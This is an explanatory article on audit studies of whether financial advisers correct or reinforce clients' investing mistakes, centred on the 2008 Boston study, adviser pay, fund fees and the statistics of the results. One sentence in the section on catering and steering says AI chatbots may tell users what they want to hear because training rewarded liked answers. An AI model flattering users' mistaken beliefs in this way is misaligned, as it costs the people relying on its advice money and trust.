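# Audit studies of whether financial advisers correct or reinforce their clients' mistakes, and what they suggest about AI advisers

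## How are financial advisers paid, and what is an audit study?

Financial advisers tell people which funds to buy, how much to keep in shares or bonds, and when to sell. Many clients have mistaken ideas about investing. Ideally, advisers would correct these, which economists call debiasing. To find out whether they do, economists run audit studies, field experiments in which trained people pose as ordinary clients and record the advice they get. The best-known one took place in Boston in 2008. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) reported in *The Market for Financial Advice* that advisers failed to correct their clients and often reinforced mistakes that earned the advisers money. Many people now ask AI chatbots about their savings, which raises the same worry. To judge this evidence, readers need to know how advisers are paid and which investment mistakes cost clients money.

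### Who the advisers are and what they earn

Retail advisers serve households rather than institutions such as pension funds. The United States has two legal kinds, which the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes roughly as follows. Brokers buy and sell investments for clients and may recommend particular ones; they typically earn a commission on each transaction. Investment advisers monitor an account and give continuing advice; they typically earn a yearly percentage of the account's value. Some advisers also charge by the hour. People commonly call both kinds "financial advisers". Many firms are registered as both, so a client may not know which kind of professional they are dealing with.

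Suppose a broker puts a client's $80,000 into a stock fund run by Capital Group, the company behind the widely sold American Funds, using Class A shares, which carry an upfront sales charge (a "load"). On a purchase of that size, the client pays 4.50 percent, or $3,600, according to Capital Group's *Reducing sales charges on Class A, 529-A and ABLE-A shares*. That leaves $76,400 to invest. The broker's firm receives 3.75 percent of the purchase, or $3,000, according to Capital Group's *Financial professional compensation*. It then collects 0.25 percent of the investment a year, initially about $190, for as long as the client stays in the fund.

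An adviser who charges a percentage of assets earns less at the start. NerdWallet's *What Will a Financial Advisor Cost You?* cites a 2026 industry survey that found an average rate of 0.96 percent a year, or $768 on this account. The survey also found an average hourly fee of $307, so five hours of advice would cost $1,535. The table shows what each adviser's firm receives if the account stays the same size.

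| Pay model | First year | Ten years | First year if the client buys a no-load index fund instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on a Class A stock fund | $3,191 | $4,910 | Little or nothing |
| 0.96 percent of assets a year | $768 | $7,680 | $768 |
| $307 an hour, five hours, once | $1,535 | $1,535 | $1,535 |

As the last column shows, a broker on commission gives up about $3,000 by recommending a cheap fund without a load, while the other two advisers lose nothing. Those two have conflicts too. An adviser paid a percentage of assets earns nothing on money that the client uses to pay off a mortgage or leaves in an employer's retirement plan, and one who bills by the hour has a reason to prolong the work. On these figures, the percentage fees add up to more than the commission after a little more than five years, and the SEC points out that people who seldom trade may do better paying per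 transaction.

Commissions are also easy to overlook. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, notes that advisers paid by commission don't bill their clients. The money comes out of the products they sell, so a client can easily think the advice was free.

The industry has been moving away from commissions. Asset-based fees make up 72.4 percent of advisers' pay and commissions 23 percent, according to *More Than 72% of Financial Advisors Are Compensated by Fee-Based Models* (2025), a survey by the research firm Cerulli. Hourly billing remains rare. Envestnet's *RIA financial planning fees vs. financial advisors*, the source of the survey averages above, covered 491 advisers and found that 12 percent of those at registered investment advisory firms charged hourly fees for planning work, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Choice of Financial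 Adviser Can Dramatically Affect Retirement Savings* (2022) reports that advisers whose clients have under $1 million are more likely than advisers in general to also charge fixed or hourly fees. So a finding about commission-paid advisers in 2008 describes a smaller, but not negligible, part of the American market today.

### Index funds, active funds and one percentage point

A mutual fund pools many people's money and buys a portfolio with it. An index fund buys a whole market, such as the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500, and does not try to beat it. That takes little work, so the fee can be very low. An actively managed fund employs people to pick investments they expect to do better than the market, and charges more.

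The gap between the two fees may look trivial. Suppose the $80,000 earns 6 percent a year before fees for 30 years, in one case with no fee and in the other with a fee of one percentage point:

- without the fee: $80,000 × 1.06³⁰ ≈ $459,500
- with the fee: $80,000 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ $345,800

The difference is about $113,700, which is a quarter of the final sum and more than the client originally invested. It is this large because the client loses both the fees and what they would have earned in later years. The proportion barely depends on the assumed return. The SEC's *Fees make a big difference* (2001) uses a 10 percent return and finds that one extra point in expenses leaves the balance 18 percent smaller after 20 years; the calculation above gives 17 percent over the same period. Smaller fee differences also matter. In the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* on fees, $100,000 growing at 4 percent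 for 20 years ends up nearly $30,000 lower with a 1 percent fee than with a 0.25 percent fee.

An active fund could be worth its price if its managers beat the market by more than the fee. Most managers who buy large American companies have not. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which owns the S&P 500, keeps a regular count called SPIVA. According to Edwards's *SPIVA By the Numbers*, it lists every active fund on sale at the start of a period and counts how many both survived and beat the benchmark. All the others count as failures, including funds that closed, since bad funds close more often and leaving them out would make the industry look better. Of active funds in large American companies, 79 percent fell short in 2025, and 89 percent fell short over the five years to the end of 2025. A smaller share, 67 percent, trailed the index in the first half of 2026, according to Ganti, Flaherty and Didio's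 *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*. A majority of these funds beat the index in only three of 25 years, according to *Measuring the Managers* (2026) on the company's Indexology Blog.

S&P sells indices and gains when people buy index funds, so a second source is useful. The fund-research firm Morningstar compares active funds with actual index-tracking funds in the same category. In the year to June 2026, just over 40 percent of active funds survived and beat the average of those index funds. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* reports from the same research that the ten-year success rates were much lower for funds investing in large American companies. Only 5 percent of those specialising in fast-growing companies succeeded, compared with 10.5 percent of those with a blended style and 25.5 percent of those that look for cheap shares.

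Fees don't fully explain why accounts trail the market. *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, reports that 67 percent of institutional accounts invested in large companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees.

Active funds did better in some other categories. In the first half of 2026, only 38 percent of active bond funds, averaged across categories, and 35 percent of active funds in small foreign companies fell behind their benchmarks. Morningstar also found that in 16 of 20 categories, choosing among the cheapest fifth of active funds improved the odds of picking a winner. An adviser in an audit study who recommends an active fund is therefore not necessarily giving bad advice. It depends on the fund, its price and what the client held before. Moving a client from a cheap, broad American index fund to an expensive active fund in the same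 market is much harder to defend.

### Two mistakes that clients bring with them

Returns chasing means buying funds or sectors because they did well recently. It would make sense if recent winners kept winning, and sometimes they do. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* that 29 percent of the large-company funds in the top quarter for 2023 stayed there in both of the next two years, when luck alone would give about 6 percent. Of the 164 funds in the top quarter for 2021, none stayed there through 2025, but this is weak evidence against returns chasing because luck alone would have left fewer than one. The three-year results are stronger evidence. Among large-company funds in the top quarter for the three years to the end of 2022, only 6 percent made the top quarter for the following three years, compared with 49 percent of those in the bottom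 quarter. Someone who bought the winners at the end of 2022 chose a very bad time, and they could not have known from past returns whether those funds would keep winning or fall behind.

These figures exclude funds that hold a single industry, so they are evidence more about investors chasing managers than about investors chasing fashionable sectors. Fund buyers don't always choose badly. Morningstar found that over ten years, the average dollar in active funds did better than the average active fund in 16 of 20 categories. That comparison reflects how investors' money was divided among funds, but it can't show whether they bought late and sold early.

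Chasing returns can also cost the client money with each switch between funds. Capital Group doesn't charge customers again if they move the proceeds of a sale into another of its funds within 90 days. But a client who switches to a competitor's fund with a load pays again, which may be another $3,600 on $80,000, and the broker earns income from the switch.

The other mistake is to hold too much of an employer's stock. Many employees build up shares in their own company through pay or a retirement plan, and they like holding them because they know the business. But a single company can fail, and its employees then lose their salary and savings at the same time, as those at the energy company Enron did in 2001.

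Even without a collapse, large swings reduce growth. A stock that rises 50 percent one year and falls 30 percent the next has an average return of 10 percent a year, but it turns $100 into only $105. A fund that rises 20 percent and then stays flat has the same average return and turns $100 into $120. Investors as a group demand a higher return for bearing the risk of the whole market, because diversifying can't remove it. They have no reason to demand more for the extra risk of a single company, since a low-cost index fund removes almost all of it.

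An adviser whose income comes from product sales benefits from encouraging the mistake of chasing returns, because it produces trades. The same adviser benefits from correcting the mistake of holding employer stock, because the adviser earns money only if the client sells the stock and buys something else.

### How an audit study works

The method comes from research on discrimination. Fair-housing groups and government agencies in the United States sent pairs of testers, one Black and one White but otherwise alike on paper, to ask about the same flats and houses, and compared what the agents showed them. Labour economists did the same by sending matched job applicants, and later invented résumés, to employers. Mullainathan ran a well-known résumé experiment with Marianne Bertrand before he studied financial advice.

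In the financial version, the researchers draw up a list of advisers and recruit auditors, who pose as clients. Each auditor learns a script that includes an age, an occupation, a sum of money, an existing portfolio and some opening remarks about what the client hopes to do with the money. The script has several versions that differ in the feature under study. For example, the portfolio might hold last year's best performers in one version and mostly the employer's stock in another. The researchers randomly assign a version to each adviser. Straight after the meeting, the auditor fills in an exit survey about what the adviser asked and recommended, whether the adviser praised or criticised the existing portfolio, and whether fees came up.

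Because advisers and clients were matched at random, the advisers who met one kind of client should resemble, on average, those who met the other. Any difference in the advice beyond what luck would produce must then come from the difference in the clients. An audit with more visits can detect smaller differences. In an invented example, advisers recommend an active fund in 60 of 100 visits with one script and in 40 of 100 with another. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. A study of that size can detect large effects but will miss many modest ones.

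Researchers use audits because brokerage records, though they cover millions of real accounts, can mislead about how advisers respond to clients' mistakes, partly because clients choose their advisers. Suppose half of all advisers would talk a client out of chasing returns and the other half would go along with it. Clients who want to chase returns shop around and stay with someone who agrees with them, so the records would show nearly every returns-chaser with an agreeable adviser. A reader might wrongly conclude that advisers cause the habit, or at least that almost none resist it. The records also show trades but not conversations, so a client who ignored good advice looks the same as one who got bad advice. In an audit, the researcher picks the adviser and sets the client's beliefs in advance, and the auditor hears what the adviser recommends.

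Audits also have limitations. Auditors know which part they are playing and may unintentionally push the adviser towards an answer, and they report from memory. Researchers can limit these problems by rotating auditors through the scripts and not telling them what result to expect. They can do less about the timing, because an audit usually captures a first meeting, when the adviser is trying to win a new customer. A client of ten years might hear something else. Audits also leave out the shopping around that makes client records misleading but is part of real life. They therefore measure the advice on offer, which may be better or worse than the advice that people with a given belief end up taking.

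### Catering and steering

Suppose an auditor reports that the adviser warmly approved of a plan to buy last year's best technology funds. There are at least two possible explanations. The adviser may have been catering, which means giving advice that matches what the client already believes in order to win or keep the client. Or the adviser may have been steering, which means moving the client towards a product that pays the adviser a commission, whatever the client believes.

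Advisers who cater and advisers who steer will say the same thing to a client who chases returns, so an auditor can't tell from the visit which motive is behind the advice. Their advice differs when the client is fond of shares in their employer. An adviser who caters will leave the shares alone, while one who steers will urge the client to sell them and buy a fund that charges a load. Steering can therefore correct a mistake, at least partly, and catering can leave one in place even when the adviser earns nothing from it that day.

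The two also call for different remedies. Ending commissions would remove the main reason to steer clients towards expensive funds, but an adviser paid a percentage fee may still flatter clients to keep them. An AI chatbot with nothing to sell may also tell users what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy, because its training rewarded answers that people liked.

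## How did the Boston study separate self-interest from the wish to please?

An adviser who wants to please the client and one who acts out of financial self-interest will both approve when a client wants to buy last year's winners. To tell the two motives apart, Mullainathan and colleagues also needed clients whose opinions went against the adviser's financial interest, so they sent auditors with four different portfolios to advisers in greater Boston and compared the reactions. According to *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief from ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation that helped to set up the audit, the aim was to learn whether advisers recommend what earns them commissions or what earns the client the highest return. The four portfolios also made it possible to test whether advisers say what they think the client wants to hear.

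### Four clients and their savings

The auditors made 284 visits between April and August 2008. The financial crisis then ended the study early, as Boston firms were cutting advisers and arranging more visits became almost impossible.

All the auditors asked for help with retirement savings held outside their employer's plan. Those in their early 30s had about $50,000 to invest, and those in their mid to late 40s had about $100,000. People with this much to invest mostly use banks, retail investment firms and small independent advisers. Most of the advisers in the study worked on commission. Very few charged by the visit, since advisers who do usually look for wealthier clients.

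| Portfolio | Visits | What the client held | What the client wanted or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent winners | 103 | 30% in one sector that did well in 2007, 20% or 35% in bonds, the rest in an S&P 500 index fund | Wanted to find more industries that had done well recently |
| Employer stock | 62 | 30% in the employer's shares, 20% or 35% in bonds, the rest in an S&P 500 index fund | Thought well of the employer |
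| Index funds | 49 | 20% or 35% in bonds, the rest in low-fee American index funds | Had no mistaken belief |
| Cash | 70 | A short-term certificate of deposit, which is a fixed-term bank savings product | Would accept more risk for a higher return |

The share in bonds depended on the client's age. The winning sectors were telecommunications, oil and gas, metals and mining, and aerospace and defence. Mullainathan and colleagues chose 30 percent partly to leave advisers room to recommend more of the same, and partly because advisers might remember a more extreme portfolio if they saw it twice.

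The first two portfolios in the table differ only in that 30 percent and in what the client says about it. Even the clients with a mistaken belief kept most of their money in bonds and a cheap index fund, so an adviser who wanted to correct them had fairly little to change.

### What the mistakes cost

To measure the harm from holding employer stock, the researchers used the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. It is a portfolio's return above that of a riskless investment, divided by the standard deviation of the portfolio's returns, a measure of how widely they swing.

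Their example, which they credit to the economist John Campbell, assumes that the stock market earns 6 percent a year above the riskless rate with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The employer's shares earn the same 6 percent, because on average they move one for one with the market, but their standard deviation is 50 percent. For a client with 30 percent in those shares and 70 percent in the market, the calculation runs as follows:

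- return above the riskless rate: 6 percent, the same as for the market alone
- variance: 0.7² × 0.2² + 0.3² × 0.5² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.0589
- standard deviation: √0.0589 ≈ 24.3 percent
- Sharpe ratio: 6 ÷ 24.3 ≈ 0.247, compared with 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 for the market alone

This client's portfolio earns 6 percent at a risk of 24.3 percent. An investor with the market's Sharpe ratio would earn about 7.3 percent at the same risk. Mullainathan and colleagues put the loss at 1.29 percentage points a year, or $1,032 on $80,000. That figure puts a dollar value on the extra risk and is not money that would leave the account. Someone who sold the shares and bought an index fund would expect the same 6 percent with smaller swings.

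The example leaves out these clients' bonds. If the bonds count as riskless and the other assumptions stay the same, the loss rises to about 1.5 percentage points for the younger clients and 1.8 for the older ones, because the employer's shares then make up more of their risky investments. The example also leaves out the risk of losing the job and the savings together. But the result depends heavily on how volatile the employer's shares are. With a standard deviation of 30 percent instead of 50, the loss in the original example falls to about $260 a year.

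The estimate for returns chasing is weaker because it rests on how the four sectors performed in one very unusual period. Over the year and a half after the visits ended, they trailed the S&P 500 by an average of about 6.5 percentage points a year. On 30 percent of a portfolio, that is a shortfall of $1,000 to $2,000 a year, depending on the portfolio's size. If the sectors had beaten the index, the same method would have shown a profit from the same mistake.

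The index portfolio had little wrong with it. A good adviser might have suggested adding some foreign shares, although Mullainathan and colleagues doubt that this would clearly have helped, because exchange rates move so much. The danger for these clients was that an adviser would move them into actively managed funds. With average fees, those funds would cost about one percentage point a year more, or $500 to $1,000 at first. The researchers calculate that this would reduce the expected final sum by about 13 percent over 15 years and 24 percent over 30.

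### What each kind of adviser would do

Mullainathan and colleagues expected the wish for income to make advisers encourage clients' beliefs that generate fees and correct those that don't. They also expected the fear of losing a client to make advisers reluctant to contradict any strong belief. The table shows how three simplified advisers would behave under these assumptions.

| Client's portfolio | Adviser who debiases | Adviser who caters | Adviser who maximises fees |
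|---|---|---|---|
| Recent winners | Discourages it and spreads the money across the market | Encourages it | Encourages it, because each new favourite sector means another trade |
| Employer stock | Discourages it and suggests cheap, broad funds | Leaves the shares alone | Discourages it and suggests funds that pay the adviser |
| Index funds | Supports it, perhaps adding foreign shares | Supports it | Discourages it and suggests actively managed funds |
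| Cash | Suggests cheap, broad funds | Has no strong belief to agree with | Suggests actively managed funds with high fees |

Visits by auditors holding recent winners can't separate catering from fee-seeking, no matter how many there are. The prediction for an adviser who maximises fees is also less certain than it looks, because spreading the client's money across the market would earn a commission too. But it would earn that commission only once, while a client who keeps moving between sectors pays repeatedly.

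The employer-stock portfolio isolates catering, because only an adviser trying to please the client would support keeping the stock. An adviser correcting the client's mistake and one seeking fees would both recommend selling, though they would recommend different replacements. The index portfolio isolates fee-seeking, because it gives the adviser little to correct, and recommending expensive funds would not flatter any belief the client holds.

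These comparisons describe the market as a whole, because the auditors seldom returned to the same firm. In an invented group of 100 advisers, 30 debias, 20 cater and 50 maximise fees. If each behaved exactly as the table predicts, 70 would support the recent winners, 20 the employer stock and 50 the index funds. A researcher could work out how many advisers were of each type from those three totals alone. Only advisers who cater would support the employer stock, so there must be 20 of them. Subtracting them from the 70 who support recent winners leaves the 50 who maximise fees, and subtracting them from the 50 who support index funds leaves the 30 who debias.

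A real adviser may both want the commission and worry about offending the client, and may respond with mild criticism or none. The cash portfolio helps separate these motives because it shows what advisers recommend when the client has no strong belief to contradict. If they suggested active funds to clients with cash but were less willing to suggest them to clients who liked their employer's shares, the client's belief would be one likely reason.

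These comparisons are less precise because the study ended early. The index portfolio is the best test for steering, but it has the fewest visits. If advisers are about evenly divided, a comparison of 103 visits with 49 has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With 120 visits in each group, the margin would have been about 13 points.

### Training the auditors and checking the visits

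A company that specialises in financial audits recruited college-educated men and women in the two age groups. The recruits studied an online text about investing, attended a training session by video and took a short test. About 10 percent failed the test and did not take part. On average, the auditors with each portfolio were similar in age, assigned income and amount to invest, and women made up 75 to 80 percent of each portfolio group.

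Each auditor phoned an assigned adviser and arranged a meeting of about an hour. The script fixed the client's income, employer, savings and investment strategy. The auditors used their own names and told the truth about their marriages and children, which made it easier to talk naturally. They brought a handwritten or printed copy of the portfolio, and the researchers varied the funds and exact amounts so that an adviser would not recognise it from an earlier visit. Only one adviser remarked that the clients' funds were all exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell like shares.

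In half the sample, the auditors also followed a script about fees. They asked what the recommended products cost, said the cost seemed high and asked the adviser to explain it. The researchers did not use this script in the whole sample because they worried that it would make the client seem unusually knowledgeable or spoil the mood of the meeting.

As a check against cheating, the auditors had to send in the adviser's business card, and the audit company could phone to confirm the visit. A research associate also made random spot checks. The auditors took notes during the meeting and had 24 hours to complete an online survey, which they had to submit to be paid. The researchers dropped one auditor who repeatedly finished late.

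Neither the audit company nor the auditors knew why the researchers had chosen these portfolios. The company believed that the study was assessing the quality of financial advice and that the scripts varied to avoid suspicion. This made the auditors less likely to try to draw out a particular answer. But they had just learned the basics of investing, and some could have guessed that putting 30 percent into last year's best sector was a mistake.

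A more serious weakness is that each auditor played only one kind of client. The researchers did this to avoid confusion and retraining, but it can mix up the effect of the portfolio with the effect of the person. If the auditors who carried the index portfolio happened to seem more open to suggestions, advisers might have pushed them harder for that reason alone. Assigning auditors to portfolios at random makes such an imbalance less likely, and the researchers' statistical tests treat visits by the same auditor as related. The results are still less precise than they would be if the visits were independent. As an invented example, suppose each auditor makes ten visits and a tenth of the variation in advice comes from differences between auditors. A hundred visits then provide about as much information as 53 independent ones.

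### Turning a conversation into data

The researchers relied mainly on how advisers reacted to the client's existing portfolio. The funds that each adviser recommended would have been the most direct measure, but in 84 visits, about 30 percent of the total, the adviser refused to give specific advice until the client moved money to the firm.

The survey asked: "Did the adviser make any comments about how you should modify your existing portfolio?" Auditors chose one of three answers:

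- The adviser encouraged them to invest more in the existing strategy.
- The adviser told them to keep the existing allocation but not to invest more in it.
- The adviser discouraged them from investing more in the existing strategy.

Mullainathan and colleagues turned these answers into two yes-or-no measures. Encouragement is "yes" only for the first answer and discouragement only for the third, so the middle answer counts as "no" on both. They excluded the cash visits because those clients had asked for a new strategy and the adviser could hardly support the old one. That left 214 visits, and the survey produced 206 usable answers.

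The encouragement measure counts the middle answer as a lack of support, even when the adviser gave good advice by telling the client to leave the index portfolio alone. The discouragement measure is better for that portfolio, but it doesn't distinguish an adviser who told the client to add some foreign shares from one who wanted to replace everything with expensive funds, if the auditor chose the third answer in both cases. With employer stock, "discouraged" might mean anything from a warning against buying more to a firm instruction to sell.

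The auditors also recorded whether the adviser's first reaction was positive or negative, whether the adviser recommended index funds or actively managed ones, and whether the adviser mentioned fees without being asked. They also said whether they would go back to the adviser with their own money. An adviser who tells a client to sell their employer's shares and then recommends an actively managed fund looks more like someone seeking fees than an adviser who gives the same advice about the shares but recommends an index fund.

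### Pay and the first meeting

Mullainathan and colleagues changed which advice was profitable by varying what the client owned. They did not vary the adviser's pay. A direct test of commissions would assign some advisers to a commission and others to a fixed salary, then send them identical clients. The Boston design separates the motives only if the table includes every plausible one, and the table leaves out sincere belief. An adviser who sincerely thinks active funds are worth their price would also talk a client out of index funds, so the results would not distinguish that adviser from one who wants the fee.

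Comparing advisers who were paid in different ways might have helped separate the two motives, but the study included too few who didn't depend on commissions. The researchers also couldn't look up how each adviser was paid, because the audit company didn't tell them who the advisers were.

Every visit was a first meeting, when advisers probably have the strongest reason to avoid an argument. An adviser who says nothing about the employer's shares may be catering, or may plan to recommend selling the shares a few months later, when the client is more trusting. These two cases look the same in a single visit, so the study may overstate how common catering is over the whole relationship and understate how common steering is.

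## What did the Boston advisers recommend, and does it show that they reinforced biases?

Most of the Boston advisers told their clients to change their portfolios, whatever the clients held. They did so most often when clients held index funds, the only invested portfolio that needed little change. Mullainathan and colleagues claim more broadly in their abstract that advisers often reinforce the mistakes they profit from. Their figures are good evidence that advisers pushed clients out of cheap index funds, but weaker evidence that advisers reinforced mistakes.

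### How advisers reacted to each portfolio

The table shows how the auditors classified the adviser's comments on the existing portfolio. It leaves out the clients with cash.

| Client's portfolio | Answers | Encouraged more of the same | Said to keep it but not add to it | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent winners | 103 | 20 (19.4%) | 22 (21.4%) | 61 (59.2%) |
| Employer stock | 62 | 6 (9.7%) | 13 (21.0%) | 43 (69.4%) |
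| Index funds | 41 | 1 (2.4%) | 5 (12.2%) | 35 (85.4%) |
| All three | 206 | 27 (13.1%) | 40 (19.4%) | 139 (67.5%) |

Mullainathan and colleagues give percentages for each portfolio, from which the counts can be worked out. Auditors made 49 visits with the index portfolio, but the 2.4 percent reported for it matches one adviser out of 41 and no whole number out of 49. The other two groups account for 165 of the 206 answers, which also leaves 41. The 2.4 percent is therefore a single visit, and all eight missing answers come from the index group, the smallest of the three.

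The advisers criticised the index funds more often than either of the two portfolios that contained a mistake. Advisers who mainly corrected mistakes would have argued against those two and left the index funds alone. The index portfolio's main flaw was its lack of foreign shares, but this can't explain the result, because the other two portfolios were also almost entirely American and had a further problem.

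### Encouragement was the exception

Only about one in five advisers encouraged clients to keep chasing returns, and three times as many argued against it. Yet ideas42 wrote in its brief that a majority of the advisers supported misperceptions that helped them earn commissions. Returns chasing was the only mistake in the study that fits this description, and even if leaving the portfolio alone counts as support, only 42 of 103 advisers (41 percent) supported it. The headline in the trade publication ThinkAdvisor, *Most Advisors Caught Failing Clients in Research Sting* (2012), may fairly describe how advisers treated the index clients, but most of those who met a returns-chaser gave at least some of the right advice.

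Advisers therefore "reinforced" biases only in a relative sense. They were more likely to encourage returns chasing, which could bring them repeated fees, than holding employer stock or index funds, which brought them little or nothing. That is a real finding if the gaps are reliable, but it could hold even if most returns-chasers hear from their advisers that their plan is bad.

The results also don't fit any mixture of the three simplified types of adviser that the portfolios were meant to distinguish. An adviser who debiases would support the index funds, one who maximises fees would encourage the recent winners, and one who caters would approve of both, so none of them would object to both portfolios. But if the same 100 advisers met both kinds of client, the Boston percentages imply that about 59 would argue against the recent winners and about 85 against the index funds. That makes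 144 objections, so at least 44 advisers would object to both portfolios, and they would be the largest group.

The advisers may have wanted clients to move their whole accounts. Advisers earn a commission on any new purchase, which gives them a reason to find fault with whatever the client already owns. On this reading, they were steering clients, but more crudely than the study's predictions assumed, because they gave up the repeated fees from a client who chases returns in order to make an immediate sale. A more innocent explanation is that people who ask for advice usually expect to change something. Mullainathan and colleagues say it might not be surprising that advisers suggested changes, but they find it more telling that advisers did so even when the client had a low-fee, diversified portfolio.

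### What the advisers recommended instead

Advisers recommended actively managed funds in 142 of the 284 visits, or half, and index funds in 21, or about 7.5 percent. In at least 121 visits they recommended neither, partly because in 84 visits the adviser would not give specific advice until the client transferred money. Mullainathan and colleagues compare this to a car dealer who demands a down payment before allowing a test drive. Many clients would therefore have to choose an adviser before finding out what the advice was.

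The refusals may also make the preference for active funds look weaker than it was. If none of those 84 advisers named a type of fund, then active funds came up in 142 of the remaining 200 visits, or 71 percent, while index funds came up in 10.5 percent. The true figure for active funds is probably between 50 and 71 percent, since an adviser could decline to suggest specific funds and still speak well of active management.

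Advisers mentioned fees without prompting in 160 of the 281 visits for which the auditors answered that question, but the count includes remarks such as "this is a no-load fund", which leave out the yearly charge. Many advisers who discussed fees played them down, for example by saying that a 2 percent fee was not much above the industry average. On $80,000, that fee is $1,600 a year. Advisers raised the subject more often with older auditors, perhaps because they expected older clients to ask about it.

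The advice on how to divide the money was better. On average, advisers suggested putting 66 percent in shares, 24 percent in bonds and 9 percent in cash, with about 27 percent of the portfolio abroad. Most asked for facts they would need to give this advice, including the client's age (83 percent), income (75 percent) and employer's retirement plan (89 percent). They recommended more shares to clients with higher incomes and less cash to married clients, which makes some sense because a higher income or a spouse's earnings can cushion a loss.

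Other patterns are harder to justify. Advisers recommended more cash to women than to men, and a smaller share in stocks to clients with more to invest. Their reactions to the client's existing portfolio did not clearly differ by sex. Women heard encouragement an estimated 1 percentage point less often than men and discouragement an estimated 9 points less often, with margins of error of 21 and 25 points. Men made only about a quarter of the visits, so the study could easily have missed a substantial difference.

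### How reliable are the gaps?

The standard error of a gap between two groups measures how much the gap would vary by luck from one sample to another. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score, and researchers usually rule out luck as the explanation when the z-score is above about 2.

Advisers encouraged returns-chasers 9.7 percentage points more often than they encouraged clients with employer stock. This result is borderline (the z-score is about 1.8, or 1.7 with another common formula). If advisers in general treated the two groups alike, a gap this large would still appear in roughly one study in 14. Advisers argued against the index funds 26 percentage points more often than against the recent winners, which is strong evidence of a difference (the z-score is about 3.6, or 3.0 with the other formula).

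These calculations treat every visit as independent, although the same auditor made several. If this repetition reduced the information as much as in the previous section's invented example, where 100 visits gave only as much information as 53 independent ones, the z-scores would fall to about 1.3 and 2.6.

Mullainathan and colleagues dealt with this in a regression, a statistical model that compared the portfolios while holding constant the auditor's age, the assigned income and the month of the visit. Recent winners are the baseline in each row of the table, and all figures are in percentage points.

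| Comparison with recent winners | Simple gap | Regression estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged, employer stock | −9.7 | −16.5 | 8.1 |
| Encouraged, index funds | −17.0 | −28.4 | 11.1 |
| Argued against, employer stock | +10.1 | +11.0 | 9.1 |
| Argued against, index funds | +26.1 | +39.7 | 9.9 |

The case for reinforcement looks better in the regression. The estimate for encouraging employer stock is just over twice its standard error, but the estimate for arguing against employer stock is less than twice its own, so whether advisers treated the two mistakes differently depends on which measure is used. The index result holds on both measures. It barely changes with added controls for sex, marital status, children and the amount invested, and it appears among clients with $50,000 as well as those with $100,000.

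The regression estimates are surprisingly larger than the simple gaps. Random assignment should make the groups alike, so controlling for other variables should change little. The groups had almost the same average age and income, so these can't account for the shift, which leaves the month. Some portfolios seem to have gone out more in certain months, and advisers' reactions seem to have changed over the summer. The effect is considerable. The model implies that the advisers who met index clients would have encouraged recent winners about 31 percent of the time, compared with the 19 percent that returns-chasers actually encountered. Adjusting for the month is therefore reasonable, but the evidence on employer stock then depends heavily on the adjustment.

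The eight missing index answers could also affect the results. Under the extreme assumption that all eight advisers encouraged the client, the encouragement rate would be 9 out of 49, or 18 percent, almost the same as for recent winners. The share arguing against the index funds would fall to 71 percent, which would no longer be clearly different from the share for recent winners. If half of the eight had argued against the portfolio, the share would be 80 percent and the z-score about 2.7, so the main finding would still hold.

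### Did the advisers cater to their clients?

Mullainathan and colleagues also report some evidence of catering. In the introduction to their June 2010 draft, they say that advisers neither actively encouraged nor discouraged clients who held employer stock, perhaps because criticizing a client's employer would hurt the adviser's credibility. In the conclusion, they make the stronger claim that advisers always praised the client's earlier choices.

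The recorded reactions don't support this. The adviser's first reaction to the portfolio was positive in 35 of 206 visits (17 percent) and negative in 82 (40 percent). Sixty-nine percent of advisers argued against adding to employer stock. In the regression, a negative first reaction was an estimated 25 percentage points more common with employer stock than with recent winners, though this is another borderline result. An adviser who was afraid to offend a loyal employee would be expected to criticize employer stock less often.

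The results for the index clients somewhat support a milder form of catering. Advisers were about 20 percentage points more likely to react positively at first to the index funds than to the recent winners, and then about 40 points more likely to argue against them. Some advisers may have used praise to put the client at ease before selling something else. Or they may have recognised a good portfolio but had nothing to gain from leaving it alone. The survey recorded only whether the first reaction was positive, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

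The best evidence for catering is that advisers were much less likely to suggest actively managed funds to clients with employer stock. Recommending other funds would have implied that these clients were wrong about their stock, but an adviser interested only in the commission would have recommended them anyway. However, Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that advisers may instead have taken these clients for passive investors who would not want an active fund. The study's data can't show which explanation is right. The evidence for steering is much stronger, because steering appears in the advisers' recommendations as well as in their reactions to the index portfolio.

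### The later visits and the claim about fiduciaries

The research continued after 2008. *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar, 2025), a set of slides for a reunion at the MIT Sloan School of Management, gives results from 456 visits in Boston and New York. Advisers encouraged the client's strategy in 13 percent of these visits and suggested changing it in 67 percent. They recommended active funds in 50 percent and index funds in 10 percent, and mentioned fees unprompted in 60 percent.

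If the 456 visits include the original 284, subtraction gives rough results for the 172 new ones. Advisers recommended active funds in about 86 of them, again half. They recommended index funds in about 25, or 14 percent, nearly twice the original rate. So the preference for active funds appears to have persisted outside the summer 2008 sample, and advice to buy index funds remained uncommon.

We can't yet tell from the larger sample whether advisers reinforce mistakes, because the slides don't break the new visits down by portfolio. They include a regression, but it has the same coefficients and 204 observations as the one in the June 2010 draft. They also don't give the dates of the extra visits or the number in each city. It is also unclear why the slides list 456 visits as the base for the reactions to the client's strategy, when the Boston analysis left the cash clients out of that measure.

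The scripts may also have changed. Schoar describes auditors asking the adviser's opinion about putting a large fraction of their money into last year's winning sectors or into their employer's shares. The Boston clients of 2008 asked for help finding more winning industries, or only spoke well of their employer. A direct question about a large fraction is more likely to get a firm "no", so pooling the answers could make advisers look better at correcting mistakes than they would be in an ordinary conversation.

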